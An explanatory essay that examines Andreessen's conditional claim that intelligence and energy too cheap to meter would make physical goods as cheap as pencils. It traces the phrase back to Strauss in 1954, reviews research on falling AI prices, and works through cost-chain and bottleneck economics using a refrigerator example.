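# Andreessen's claim that cheap intelligence and energy will make goods "as cheap as pencils"

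## What did Andreessen claim about intelligence, energy and pencils?

Marc Andreessen is an American venture capitalist who invests in young technology companies in return for a share of them. In 1993 he co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser. He later co-founded the browser company Netscape and, in 2009, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). On 16 October 2023 he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on the firm's website and in his own newsletter. In it he defends technology, economic growth and free markets against what he regards as six decades of demoralisation. Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, counted 5,200 words, 15 parts and 113 uses of the phrase "We believe". The manifesto has no footnotes but ends with a list of people to read, from Adam Smith to several pseudonymous Twitter accounts.

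In the section headed "Abundance", Andreessen predicts the "ultimate result" if energy and intelligence both become "too cheap to meter": every physical good will cost as little as a pencil does.

Andreessen's firm already had money at stake in AI when he wrote, and it still does. In *The Machine Age Fund*, an August 2026 announcement, Andreessen Horowitz's partners recall backing the drone maker Skydio in 2016 and the self-driving car company Waymo in 2020. The sums have since grown. In January, Horowitz (2026) announced in *Why Are We Here?* that the firm had raised more than $15 billion, and he called AI and cryptocurrency "the key architectures of the future". Of that money, $1.7 billion was for AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion across five funds for tech startup investments* (2026). In August the firm added $1.1 billion for companies that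 make chips, memory, networking gear and robots, according to SiliconANGLE's *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (2026). Three days later, George and Raghuram (2026) wrote in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* that the firm's fifth growth fund was $8.5 billion, and gave AI as a large part of the reason.

Andreessen predicts great things from cheap AI and also profits from companies that sell it, though this does not make the pencil claim false. He partly answers this concern in the manifesto by citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value, while the rest goes to society. According to a notice under the text, the views are his alone, but the firm has continued to promote it. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen,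 2026), released on 1 January 2026, is a reissue of their 2023 discussion of the essay.

### Costs and real income

The claim depends on the economic concepts of fixed cost and marginal cost. A fixed cost, such as the cost of building a power station, does not change with the amount that customers use. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, such as one more kilowatt-hour of electricity or one more answer from a chatbot. Suppose a power station costs its owner $1 billion a year in loan repayments and staff, produces 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and burns almost no fuel. The marginal cost of a kilowatt-hour is then close to zero, but the owner still has to collect an average of ten cents for each one to avoid going bankrupt.

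"Too cheap to meter" means a unit costs so little that measuring and billing each customer's use is not worth the trouble. It does not have to mean free, since the supplier may still charge everyone a flat monthly fee to recover the fixed cost.

Real income is what a person's money will buy. If a household earns $4,000 a month and spends $400 of it on goods whose price then halves, the household has $200 to spare, which is as good as a 5% pay rise. This is the sense in which Andreessen equates a fall in price with a rise in income, and the equation is sound as long as pay holds steady. If pay fell in step with prices, the household would be no better off. The manifesto deals with this danger by way of a theory of wages: employers pay workers according to what an additional worker adds to output, technology raises that amount, and so technology drives wages up. (In January 2025 he would post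 about a world in which wages and prices crash together.)

### The argument, step by step

Andreessen's argument begins with economic growth, which he says has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. Rich countries are losing population, he writes, and the use of natural resources "has sharp limits, both real and political". He concludes that only technology can keep producing growth for ever. In his account, technology lets people make more from the same inputs, which lowers prices. Buyers spend the money they save on other things, entrepreneurs supply those things, and the process repeats. He calls this cycle the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land.

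Its "cornerstone resources" are intelligence and energy, which he describes as "ideas, and the power to make them real". He uses "intelligence" to mean more than AI. He says it grows first as more clever people around the world join the economy, second as people combine with machines in companies and networks, and third as AI extends what both people and machines can do.

Andreessen wants to place intelligence and energy in a positive feedback loop, in which more of one yields more of the other, and "drive them both to infinity". He does not describe the mechanism. One possibility is that more electricity would permit more AI, which runs in power-hungry data centres, and that AI's better problem-solving might lead to better power stations. He came close to describing the second step in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, an interview with the policy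 writer James Pethokoukis, where he gave "how to develop infinite electric power" as an example of a big problem that intelligence might solve.

A positive feedback loop can produce a limited total gain. Suppose a gain of one unit produces a further gain of *k* units, which produces a further *k*² units, and so on. The total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which converges to 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is less than one. If *k* is one half, for example, the total is twice the original gain. The total grows without limit only if *k* is one or more. The manifesto contains no estimate of anything like *k*, so it gives no reason to expect unlimited growth rather than a limited gain.

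Andreessen then writes that "the measure of abundance is falling prices". He could instead have measured quantities, such as tonnes of steel or square metres of housing. Because he measures abundance by price, he needs an example of a good so cheap that people have stopped thinking about its price, and in the next paragraph he chooses the pencil. Pencils are complex and difficult to manufacture, he writes, but "nobody gets mad if you borrow a pencil and fail to return it".

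The pencil example is meant to show that something hard to make can still cost almost nothing. It also gives a rough test of cheapness, which is whether the owner would mind losing the object. By that test, a bicycle is as cheap as a pencil if a neighbour can keep it without being asked to return it. Andreessen's phrase "too cheap to meter" goes back to a 1954 speech by Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and the pencil example to Leonard Read's 1958 essay "I, Pencil". He credits neither man, although he does quote Thomas Murray, another atomic energy commissioner of the period.

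Andreessen then urges that technology should push prices down "until as many prices are effectively zero as possible". This is a different standard from "as cheap as pencils", because pencils still have a price and shops sell them at a profit. It also covers prices across the whole economy, while the pencil comparison covered only physical goods. He then quotes the designer Buckminster Fuller on technology's power to do more and more with less, "until eventually you can do everything with nothing".

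Andreessen's inference depends on a premise he never states, which is that the other costs of making goods will fall along with the costs of intelligence and energy. The price of a chair also has to cover the timber, the machinery, the land under the factory and the seller's margin. For the chair to become as cheap as a pencil, these must fall too, either because they are themselves made up of intelligence and energy costs further back in production or because intelligence and energy can be used to find substitutes for them. Andreessen's own remark about the sharp limits on natural resources is a reason not to take this for granted.

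### The energy programme

Andreessen is more specific about energy, at least about quantities. He first wants everyone to rise to the level of energy consumption that developed countries have now. Then, he says, developed countries should increase their energy 1,000-fold, and after that everyone else should do the same.

Total energy use would rise by more than a factor of 1,000. If people in developed countries use *r* times as much energy as the average person in the world, the full programme would multiply world consumption by 1,000 × *r*. If *r* were 3, a value chosen only for illustration, today's population would use 3,000 times as much energy as it does now. Andreessen also thinks the planet could "quite easily" hold 50 billion people, about six times the present number. At that population, the multiple would be around 18,000.

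Andreessen wants the energy supply to come from nuclear fission now and nuclear fusion later. He calls fission a "silver bullet" that already exists, and recalls that in 1973 President Richard Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000. (Talking to Pethokoukis, he gave the deadline as 1980.) The country did not build them, but he says it could "anytime we decide we want to". He calls fusion the second silver bullet, and expects it to be threatened by the same "bad ideas" that he thinks effectively outlawed fission. He treats the obstacle as political throughout. The manifesto does not say how much a reactor costs to build, which is the most important fixed cost of nuclear power.

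This programme also does not establish the pencil claim, because it sets a quantity of energy, whereas "too cheap to meter" describes a price. If a household used 1,000 times as much energy, its bill would stay the same only if the unit price fell to a thousandth of its present level, for example from 15 cents per kilowatt-hour to 0.015 cents. It is unclear whether building a great many reactors would lower the price that far, and Andreessen does not address the question.

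### What kind of claim it is

In the pencil claim, Andreessen describes what would follow if intelligence and energy both became too cheap to meter, but he leaves open whether they will. He gives no date beyond the word "ultimate" and no calculation, even for a single product. The claim covers only physical goods, so it excludes a surgeon's fee or a university course. Andreessen is aware of this distinction. He complained to Pethokoukis that a television covering a whole wall was on its way to costing $100 while a four-year degree was on its way to $1 million, a contrast he had already drawn in a March 2023 essay on regulated sectors.

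These features limit what could count as evidence. Expensive furniture in 2026 does not refute the claim, because its condition does not yet hold, and a fall in furniture prices for an unrelated reason would not confirm it. One can examine whether the result would follow from the condition and, separately, whether the condition is getting closer to being met.

Paraphrases tend to drop the "if" from Andreessen's claim. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, described a vision of building a world of pencil-priced goods "with AI and energy costs both becoming" too cheap to meter, which makes cheap inputs part of the forecast. Meyer kept the restriction to physical goods but replaced "intelligence" with AI, which is narrower and makes the claim sound like a prediction about one industry's product. A summary on the Genetic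 Literacy Project's website dropped the restriction too, describing the manifesto's worldview as the belief that technology will end every human problem and bring "infinite abundance for all". On that reading, the claim would fail if nursing care or a house by the sea stayed expensive. The pencil sentence doesn't cover nursing care, and it covers the house only if the plot counts as a physical good.

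People who paraphrase the pencil claim as a promise have some excuse, because the sentences around it are much less careful. Andreessen writes, without an "if", that "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff", that technology can solve any material problem, and that technological progress "leads to material abundance for everyone". Describing the manifesto as a promise of plenty is fairly accurate about its overall message, but not about the pencil claim, which is conditional.

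### "Not Utopia, But Close Enough"

In a short part directly after "Abundance", Andreessen denies that he and his allies are utopians. He appeals to the economist Thomas Sowell, whose book *A Conflict of Visions* divides political thought into two outlooks. As Andreessen summarised them for Pethokoukis, people with the "constrained vision" see human beings as fallible and flawed, and look for practical changes that make things somewhat better. People with the "unconstrained vision" believe in a revolutionised world in which everything will be fair and free, with a selfless state in charge of technology. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that techno-optimists hold the constrained vision, which he describes as taking people as they are, testing ideas empirically and leaving people free to make their own choices. He later includes the unconstrained vision and Thomas More's *Utopia* in his list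 of enemies.

Andreessen writes that change happens only at the margin, meaning by small additions to what already exists, but that enough of it over a wide enough margin can still add up to something big. He calls this "slouching toward Utopia", a phrase he borrows from the economic historian Brad DeLong.

Pethokoukis raised the obvious objection that, according to critics, Andreessen himself holds the unconstrained vision, with technologists in place of the revolutionary state. Andreessen replied that he meant a better world, not a perfect one, that technologists and the things they build are as deeply flawed as everybody else, and that every new technology brings risks. This answers part of the objection. Sowell's distinction, as Andreessen presents it, concerns human nature and how societies change, and his position is at least consistent on both points. But flawed people who take small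 steps could still be wrong about where those steps lead, and denying that the world will be perfect sets no limit on how cheap or plentiful goods may become. Andreessen's own definition of the constrained vision also includes empirical testing, and his claim is hard to test because it has no date or figures.

Andreessen was less optimistic about timing than the manifesto's tone suggests. Pethokoukis asked what made him confident that the next 50 years would not repeat the disappointing progress of the last 50. Andreessen answered that they probably would repeat it, and called this "further proof that I'm not a utopian".

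## Where does "too cheap to meter" come from, and has it come true?

Lewis Strauss coined the phrase on 16 September 1954, in a speech to the National Association of Science Writers. He chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the US nuclear weapons programme and oversaw the development of nuclear power.

Strauss said he was making the forecast as a private person, not as chairman. He told the science writers that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions", but that he felt free to make a few himself. He said it was not too much to expect that "our children" would have electricity too cheap to meter in their homes. In the same sentence he predicted that they would know of great famines only from history, would travel at great speed and with little danger over the seas, under them and through the air, and would live far longer as scientists came to understand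 ageing. Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now regulates American reactors, reproduces the passage in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* and suggests that Strauss may have thought he could briefly step out of his role as chairman and that people would remember the distinction.

A few days later, reporters on the radio programme *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about the remark. He answered that power would be too cheap to meter "just as we have water today that's too cheap to be metered". Cities without water meters still paid for reservoirs and pipes through flat charges or taxes, so the comparison suggests that Strauss expected electricity bills to continue in some form.

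### Fission or fusion?

Strauss did not say what would generate the electricity. The obvious candidate was fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which was about to power the first American nuclear plants. Some defenders of the nuclear industry have argued that he meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, which no commercial power station yet uses. If they are right, his prediction, often cited as a broken promise of nuclear power, was not about the fission reactors that the industry built.

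In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, made the fullest case that Strauss meant fusion. It cited the opinions of Strauss's son, former AEC staff and a biographer. Strauss championed Project Sherwood, the AEC's secret fusion programme, but could not mention it in public. The Forum argued that this was why he had not named the power source. It added that Strauss knew nuclear power would not pay for some years, and thought that only his "children's, children's, children" might see his vision come true.

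Wellock went through Strauss's papers and found no evidence that Strauss was secretly referring to fusion. For the speech, AEC staff sent Strauss suggestions about the civilian reactor programme, the new Atomic Energy Act, the Shippingport nuclear plant and medical isotopes. The speech covered the discovery of fission, uses for its by-products and whether fission power would pay. When asked on *Meet the Press* about "commercial power from atomic piles" (the early term for fission reactors), Strauss repeated his forecast. He said the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a "very long range" prospect and stressed the "very".

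The evidence that Strauss meant fission is much stronger, mainly because it includes his own answer to a question about fission reactors. Secrecy could explain why he did not mention fusion, but he also would not have mentioned it if he had not been thinking of it. The Forum had a stronger case that he did not speak for the industry or for the AEC, where more sober estimates were circulating. James Ramey, a later AEC commissioner, said that nobody took the statement very seriously.

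The forecast is not much more plausible for fusion than for fission. A fusion plant would also use cheap fuel in an expensive machine, and it would deliver its electricity over the same wires.

### Why cheap fuel did not make electricity cheap

William Laurence, a *New York Times* science reporter who attended the speech and publicised the phrase, expected nuclear fuel to become extremely cheap within a decade. He wrote that only hydroelectric power could compete, because it has no fuel cost. But his own comparison shows that free fuel doesn't make electricity free, since hydroelectric customers still have to pay for the dam, the turbines and the lines.

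Power companies saw this at once. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion", complained that it would make electricity costs harder to explain to customers, and said utilities would welcome many more homes "with a meter in each and every one". The utilities had a commercial interest in playing down the forecast, but they were right that fuel was only a small part of the bill.

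Suppose a household pays 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, made up of 3 cents for fuel, 6 cents for the power station and its staff, and 7 cents for the wires and the billing office. (These shares are invented for illustration.) If the fuel becomes free, the price falls to 13 cents, a saving of 19%. If an input makes up a share *s* of a price, making it free can directly cut the price by at most *s*. This is a particular problem for nuclear power, because a reactor saves money on fuel by spending more on construction.

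Even if a utility recovered its fixed costs through a flat monthly fee, as Strauss might have suggested, a meter would give customers a reason not to use electricity that costs more to supply than it is worth to them. Letting people use as much as they liked for the flat fee would work if extra use cost nothing. But if every household turned on its heating at six o'clock because it was free, the utility would need more power stations and thicker cables. An extra kilowatt-hour is nearly free at three in the morning, when a nuclear plant has spare capacity, but expensive at the evening peak.

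American households still pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour, and the price has been rising lately. The Energy Information Administration, a US government statistics agency, puts the average household price at about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2023 and about 17 cents in 2025.

### Free videos

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell cited Strauss's forecast in an argument about the internet. Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, had argued in *Free: The Future of a Radical Price* (2009) that computing power, storage and transmission were becoming so cheap that businesses could profit by giving digital goods away. He expected YouTube's cost of streaming a video to halve within a year. Gladwell (2009) replied in *Priced to Sell*, his review of the book for the *New Yorker*, that Anderson was repeating Strauss's mistake. Strauss had looked at the falling cost of fuel and overlooked the power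 stations and the grid, Gladwell argued, just as Anderson was looking at the falling cost of sending one video and overlooking the number of videos and YouTube's other costs.

YouTube was then sending out about 75 billion videos a year. Gladwell wrote that "close enough to free" multiplied by 75 billion "is still a very large number". He cited a Credit Suisse estimate that YouTube would lose close to half a billion dollars in 2009. That is about two-thirds of a cent per video, too little to bother collecting from a viewer, but Google, YouTube's owner, would have to cover the total.

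Another review of the book, *What You Pay For*, published on the writer Virginia Postrel's website, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that the prophecy once made about electricity had come true for reproducing and delivering words, music and pictures. Taken literally, this is correct, since YouTube does not charge viewers by the minute. YouTube has also since become one of the world's largest advertising businesses, so Gladwell's main example is now a poor one. But his objection about fixed costs still holds, because the servers cost money, which advertisers pay.

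### Altman's two versions

In AI, the phrase is closely associated with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025, he said it looked as though "we're about to deliver on" intelligence too cheap to meter, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*. As evidence, he said OpenAI had cut the cost of each unit of intelligence by more than a factor of ten every year for five years, which comes to a factor of more than 100,000. He also described a coding task that would once have taken an expert days and that AI had finished in five minutes for less than a dollar, which is a very low price but still a charge for use.

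Altman was more guarded in March 2026, at an infrastructure conference held by the investment company BlackRock. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, he expected OpenAI to sell intelligence "on a meter", as utilities sell electricity and water. He then said it was important to make intelligence too cheap to meter, which he called an old energy-industry phrase that "didn't quite work".

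A company cannot sell something on a meter while making it too cheap to meter. Perhaps Altman was describing the business when he spoke of a meter and a distant aim when he said "too cheap to meter", or perhaps he used the phrase to mean "very cheap", as many people do. AI companies sell tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and Gizmodo pointed out that the computing power to produce them is limited. If demand exceeds supply, companies must raise the price or turn customers away. Altman was speaking to people who finance infrastructure, so he had good reason to tell them that demand would be enormous and that somebody would pay for it.

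### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

Altman's figure for the fall in price is about right by one careful measure. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance) covering mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost of a given score had fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

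In Roodman and Bye's example, an o3 model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. That is equivalent to about 80-fold a year, six times the average they report. They found that the cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and that two years later the rate is down to 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors arrive.

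They also compare AI with electricity, whose price they say fell 54 times more slowly in the century up to 1973. If that is a ratio of continuous rates of decline, electricity got about 4.6% cheaper each year, which amounts to a more than 100-fold fall over the century. Utilities continued to meter electricity even as it became much cheaper.

There are three reasons to be careful with the 13-fold figure. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Nils H. Lehr, an early commenter on their article, objected that investors are covering the AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may be due to subsidy rather than better technology. Other methods also give much smaller numbers.

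Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models. When he tracked the price of the same model from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell by only about 10% a year. This method misses most of the improvement because AI companies usually release a better model rather than cut the price of an old one. After adjusting for quality with benchmark scores, Zhu found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The 13-fold figure corresponds to 2.56 log points. Much of the gap probably arises because Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, whereas Zhu's index covers the range of models on sale. Zhu's result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data hardly changed the ranking of the models,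 but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year.

Zhu also found that the price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling. This happened because reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, which increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed how this happens in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*. A query's cost is its input tokens times their price plus its output tokens times theirs, and the model's reasoning counts as output even when the user never sees it. The Stanford-led team ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and compared every pair of models on every set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8%, the model with the lower listed price cost more to run.

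Chen and colleagues gave one competition problem, about the odds of winning a lottery, to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Both got it right by much the same method. GPT-5.2 produced 1,023 tokens at $14 per million, for a total of 1.4 cents. Gemini 3 Flash cost only $3 per million but produced 12,335 tokens, nearly all of them for working out the answer, for a total of 3.7 cents. Across all nine sets, Gemini 3 Flash cost $643 and GPT-5.2 cost $527, although Gemini's listed price was 78% lower. When the researchers excluded the cost of the tokens used for working, 70% of such reversals disappeared. In a version of the paper revised in May 2026, which added tasks where models act as agents over many steps, the share of reversals was 32%.

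Their experiment compares models at one moment, so it cannot show that AI is failing to get cheaper over time. In most comparisons, the model with the lower listed price was also cheaper to use. But the experiment does show that a falling price per token is poor evidence of a falling price for a finished piece of work. Roodman and Bye's figure avoids this problem because they count the cost of answering a whole question. However, they hold the exam fixed, while most buyers give AI longer and harder jobs as the models improve.

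### Prices, bills and meters

A customer's bill is the price multiplied by the quantity, so if the price of an answer falls 13-fold while a company asks 20 times as many questions, its bill rises by 54%. AI developers' spending has also gone up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the spending of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. These are a supplier's costs and include the training of new models, so they don't directly measure what customers pay, but they show that cheaper intelligence has not meant less money spent on producing it.

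Whether a supplier needs a meter is a separate question, which depends on how much more people would use without one. Suppose each unit costs *c* to supply, and customers who pay nothing per unit use an extra *Q* units. Some of these units are worth nearly *c* to the customer and some almost nothing, so about half the cost of supplying them is wasted on average, or roughly ½*cQ* in total. The meter is worth having if this waste exceeds the cost of metering and billing.

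If the price of the $0.0004 question in Roodman and Bye's example reflects its cost, the waste when a person with unlimited access types 30 extra questions a day is six-tenths of a cent, and no sensible company would send a bill for that. But a program can send a million questions a day, which would cost the supplier $400. So at the same price, intelligence is too cheap to meter for someone typing at a keyboard but far too expensive to give away to software. The way companies charge fits this fairly well. Ordinary chatbot users can have a free account or pay a flat monthly fee, usually with a cap on heavy use, while developers who connect their programs to a model generally pay by the token. Agents work for hours and call on a model at every step, so their rise shifts more of the demand to software, where use needs to be metered.

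AI has the same problem of high fixed costs that kept Strauss's prediction from coming true. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the owner spreads the upfront cost over five years, a period chosen only for illustration, it comes to $7.6 billion a year, and running costs are about 11% of the annual total. Free electricity would save at most that 11%. Most of the money goes on chips and buildings, which is a problem for the feedback loop in which Andreessen wants cheap energy to produce cheap intelligence. Epoch AI also reported in November that demand for chips continues to outstrip supply.

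In the short run, AI may even raise energy prices, because data centres compete with households for electricity. Gizmodo blamed OpenAI and its industry for "skyrocketing energy costs across the country". That overstates the national increase, since the average price rose by less than 10% between 2023 and 2025, though prices near large data centres may have risen more.

Neither half of Andreessen's condition is literally met at the end of 2026. American households pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour, and businesses mostly pay for AI by the token. But a literal reading may be too strict for his purposes. A furniture maker does not care whether the AI that designs a chair is metered if it adds only a fraction of a cent to the cost of each chair. By this looser standard, intelligence is already cheap enough for many routine tasks. Energy is further from meeting it, and its price has been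 rising.

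## Could every physical good become as cheap as a pencil?

In *I, Pencil*, a short essay with a pencil as its narrator, Leonard Read (1958) traced everything that goes into an ordinary wooden pencil. Read had founded the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organisation. His pencil begins as a cedar in northern California or Oregon. Loggers fell the tree with saws, trucks and rope that other people made. A mill cuts the logs into slats, dries them in a kiln and waxes them, and a factory with $4 million of machinery and buildings glues the "lead" between them. The lead is graphite from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) mixed with Mississippi clay. The brass band is made from zinc and copper, and the eraser is made with rape-seed oil from the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) and pumice from Italy. Read also includes the men who poured the concrete for the dam that powers the mill.

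Read concludes that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Millions of people contribute, few of them because they want a pencil, and nobody is in charge. He credits the "Invisible Hand", Adam Smith's image for how people end up serving others by pursuing their own interests. He argues that governments should therefore leave people free to cooperate.

Read's essay never uses the word "price", though it is known as a lesson about prices. The economist Milton Friedman made that lesson explicit when he retold the story in *Free to Choose*, his 1980 television series and book. In a later afterword to the essay, he connected it with Friedrich Hayek's account of how the price system passes on knowledge scattered among many people. If a graphite mine floods, for example, the price of graphite rises, and pencil makers use less of it without having to know about the flood. Friedman's version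 still circulates. The blog Economist Writing Every Day notes that Elon Musk posted the video on X, in a list of similar stories that goes back to Adam Smith's woollen coat.

Andreessen probably had this story in mind, since he too stresses that a pencil is much harder to make than it looks, but he doesn't mention Read or the essay. The "patron saints" listed at the end of the manifesto include Friedman and Hayek but not Read, so he may well have got the pencil from Friedman.

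Andreessen also uses the pencil for a different purpose than Read did. Read was writing about coordination, and mentions cheapness only in passing, when he praises the "unbelievably low rates" for piping gas from Texas to New York. Andreessen's main point is the low price. His wish for prices that are "effectively zero" is hard to reconcile with Friedman's lesson, because a manufacturer can't learn what is scarce from a price of exactly zero. Manufacturers could still learn this from very low prices, since a factory that buys a million parts cares whether each costs 0.4 or 0.5 cents.

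### Why pencils are cheap already

Pencils became cheap even though people pay for both energy and intelligence, partly because of specialisation. Economist Writing Every Day mentions Thomas Thwaites, who spent more than $1,000 and hundreds of hours failing to make from scratch a toaster that shops sell for a few dollars.

High volume also helps keep pencils cheap. The Foundation for Economic Education's *From Pencils to Smartphones* (2026) cites an estimate that the world made 14.5 billion pencils in 2024, and says one Tennessee company makes 70 million a year. If a factory cost $4 million, Read's figure, and made 70 million pencils a year for ten years, its machinery and buildings would add just over half a cent to the cost of each pencil.

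Finally, pencils are so small that even expensive timber would hardly affect their price. A single tree yields about 170,000 of them, according to the same article. The pencil is therefore an example that favors Andreessen's claim. A refrigerator weighs perhaps 80 kilograms, so at 50 cents it would cost about $6 a tonne, less than builders usually pay for gravel.

### A 50-cent refrigerator

If a pencil costs 50 cents, a $1,000 refrigerator would have to become 99.95% cheaper to match it. Suppose, for illustration, that the manufacturer spends 30% of the refrigerator's price on labour and energy and 60% on purchased inputs, such as steel, compressors and replacement machinery. The remaining 10% is profit and scarcity rent, which is income from owning something that others can't easily reproduce, such as a good ore deposit. If labour and energy become free at this factory alone, the refrigerator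 still costs $700.

But making steel and compressors also takes labour and energy. Suppose every supplier, back to the mine, divides its revenue in the same proportions as the manufacturer. If labour and energy are free for all these companies, only profit and rent remain. They come to $100 at the refrigerator factory, $60 among its direct suppliers (10% of $600), $36 one step further back, and so on. The total is $100/(1 − 0.6), or $250.

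A 75% fall in price would be extraordinary, but the remaining $250 would still buy 500 pencils. For the price to reach 50 cents, profit and rent at each step would have to fall to one five-hundredth of their present amount, and labour and energy would have to be very close to free. Labour and energy account for $750 across the chain, so a 99% fall in their cost would still leave $7.50, the price of 15 pencils.

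Official statistics suggest the share left over could be larger than in this example. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) separates each industry's inputs into capital, labour, energy, materials and services in its *Integrated Industry-Level Production Account (KLEMS)*. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), uses BEA and Bureau of Labor Statistics data to put capital's share of income at 42% in American private business in 2023 and 65.5% in agriculture in 2021. These are shares of value added, which is an industry's sales minus its purchases from other industries. The comparable figure for the imaginary refrigerator is 25%.

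If labour became free and payments to the owners of capital stayed the same, farmers' own contribution to the price of food would fall by only about a third. But "capital" includes tractors and barns as well as land, and tractors take labour and energy to make. Free labour and energy would therefore leave less than 65.5% of that contribution, though we can't tell from these broad shares how much less.

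### Robots and competition

The refrigerator example assumes that free intelligence means free labour. That would require robots as well as software, because an AI model can design a compressor but can't carry one across a factory. If manual work makes up two-thirds of the labour and energy cost at each step, and cheap AI and energy remove only the other third, the refrigerator costs $750. The newsletter Understanding AI says that people in Silicon Valley, including Andreessen in an earlier essay, habitually underestimate the complexity of the physical world.

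*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts this worry into a mathematical model. Human labour survives in it, even with unlimited computing power, if at least one essential physical task would need infinite computing to automate. The paper assumes that essential physical tasks of this general kind exist, so the result is a warning about what could happen rather than evidence that robots will fail.

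For the savings from robots to reach customers, rival companies must be able to buy or copy the robots. If one company owned them all, it could still charge $1,000 for a refrigerator and keep the savings. Andreessen writes that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels", but he also lists monopolies and cartels among his enemies, which suggests that markets do not always prevent them.

### Could cheap energy make materials cheap?

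The best argument for the pencil claim is that intelligence and energy can make materials less scarce. Andreessen supports this with an idea from the economist Julian Simon, who called people "the ultimate resource" because human ingenuity finds new supplies and substitutes when something runs short. He also borrows Buckminster Fuller's idea of doing more with less.

To get one kilogram of copper, a miner has to process 200 kilograms of ore that contains 0.5% copper, or 2,000 kilograms of ore that contains 0.05%. Processing that much rock is ruinously expensive today, but if robots and energy cost almost nothing, the extra rock would hardly matter, and vast amounts of poor ore would become usable.

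This would also reduce scarcity rent. The owner of a rich mine can charge more than the mine costs to run because the next-best mine costs more to work. If that extra cost is entirely labour, energy and machinery, and all three become nearly free, the owner's advantage disappears. David Ricardo, whom Andreessen cites on trade, explained the rent of farmland in much the same way. Andreessen doesn't make this argument, but he needs it to get from $250 towards 50 cents.

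Andreessen's claim holds better for some goods than for others. Cheap digging can't produce more land in central London, and people still have to put up with the waste rock it leaves. Demand could also grow faster than supply, particularly if 50 billion people each used far more energy and goods than people do now. Fuller's idea of doing more with less applies best to products that handle information. One phone can replace a camera, a map and a stereo, but a refrigerator still has to enclose a large volume of cold air.

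The blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of an economics journal, objects that AI won't create land or natural resources. This is right about land but too strong about resources, because whether a deposit is usable depends on the technology for extracting it.

### Bottlenecks

Many economists expect less from automation than Andreessen does, because they think abundance in one part of production can't make up for scarcity in another. Suppose every refrigerator needs an hour of design and paperwork and an hour of installation. If AI does the design and paperwork instantly, the same workers can supply at most twice as many refrigerators, because each one still takes an hour to install. If the installer earns $30 an hour, an installed refrigerator can't cost less than $30.

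Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this reasoning to the whole economy. They argued that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, automated goods become cheaper relative to everything else, but people don't buy enough more of them to offset the lower price, so these goods shrink as a share of spending. In one example, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated every year, yet workers end up with about two-thirds of income because the few tasks they still do are essential and therefore expensive.

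Jones and Tonetti give a formula for the size of the effect. Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, and those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP. GDP is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. The formula holds when σ is below one, which means that tasks are poor substitutes. Jones and Tonetti imagine infinitely productive AI taking over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, GDP rises by 18% by their reckoning, or nearly 19% without rounding. If total money income stayed the same, average prices would fall by about 16%, a long way from 99.95%.

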